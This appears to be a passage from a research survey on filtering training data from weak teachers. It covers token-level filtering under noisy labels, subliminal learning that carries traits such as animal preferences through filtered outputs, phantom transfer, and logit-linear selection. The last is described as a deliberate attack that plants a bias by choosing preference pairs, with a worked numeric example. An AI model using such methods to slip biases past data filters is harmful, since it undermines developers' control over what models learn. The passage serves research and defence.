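The filter may have to learn from imperfect labels. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this for pretraining data, trying to remove medical knowledge from a language model as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical knowledge, classifiers that removed individual tokens did less damage to related knowledge than classifiers that removed whole documents.

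In a test of weak labels, a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labeled part of the data. A classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model was then trained on those labels, and both classifiers were compared with better ones. The larger classifier was more accurate than the smaller one at the token level but consistently worse at the document level.

The number of labels may explain the difference. The full training data had 128,000 documents but 8.2 million labelled tokens. If the weak classifier mislabels "virus" in one passage about medicine, it still labels the word correctly in many similar passages, and the stronger classifier can learn from those. This fits the theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, in which wrong labels do little harm when they have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A mislabelled document has far fewer correctly labelled neighbours to offset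 the error.

Similarly, token classifiers lost little accuracy when they trained on coarse labels, which gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document. This suggests that a developer could start building a filter from rough judgements. But when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's filtering decisions, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text than necessary can compensate for such errors, but it also discards useful material.

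Their filter detects a subject, which is easier than detecting a wrong answer because medical words are usually recognizable, while a wrong date looks like any other date. The result is therefore better evidence for finer-grained filtering in general than for any particular method of checking a weak teacher's answers.

### Traits that survive filtering

Entirely correct answers can still change the student in ways the developer didn't intend. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from a teacher's output that is unrelated to the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original finding by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a teacher passed on its fondness for one animal through data that didn't explicitly mention the animal.

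In the usual experiment, the developer tells the teacher that it loves owls and asks it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A student that trains on the remaining lists may still name the owl as its favourite animal. No check of individual answers would catch this, because the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, and the pattern exists only across many lists.

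The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem showing that training one model on another's output tends to move it towards the other, even on unrelated questions, if both have the same starting weights. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

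Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than between copies of the same model. A student passed their test if it preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those that passed was 35.3 percentage points. With Pythia models of different sizes, 18% passed, with a median increase of 1.9 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. A weak teacher and a strong student usually differ in size, so transfer between them is likely to be weaker than between two copies of one model, but it can still occur.

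Useful skills can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered ordinary Alpaca instructions, and a student from the same base model trained on the answers. In the most successful version, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student from another base model, Nemotron, gained nothing.

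Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small LoRA adapter. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 12.9% with an empty one, close to its 8.9% rate before training.

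Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, argue that the adapter matters because it restricts how the model can change. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its parameters. Penalties that kept a larger adapter's changes small also strengthened the effect, as did more data. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia without any adapter, so LoRA adapters aren't necessary, but they are common in instruction tuning, and the multiple-choice and chess students in *Trust Functions* used them.

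Ordinary text can also pass a preference from teacher to student. In what Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, the teacher favours a target such as the United Kingdom while answering Alpaca instructions. Rules and a language model then remove every answer that refers to the target, and the language model is told exactly which preference to look for. The student still picks up the preference, sometimes even when it belongs to a different model family from the teacher. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so this filter may have failed because it missed them, a more ordinary explanation than the one for the filter that keeps only numbers.

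A model can even pass on a bias by selecting responses that other people or models wrote. In logit-linear selection, developers start from an existing set of preferred and rejected responses and measure how much a biased prompt raises a model's relative preference for the preferred one. Suppose the model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses are −42 and −44 without the prompt, and −40 and −45 with it. The difference rises from 2 to 5, so the pair scores 3. A student that trains on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the bias. This is a deliberate attack, and nobody has shown that selecting data by IFD or a trust score has the same effect by accident.
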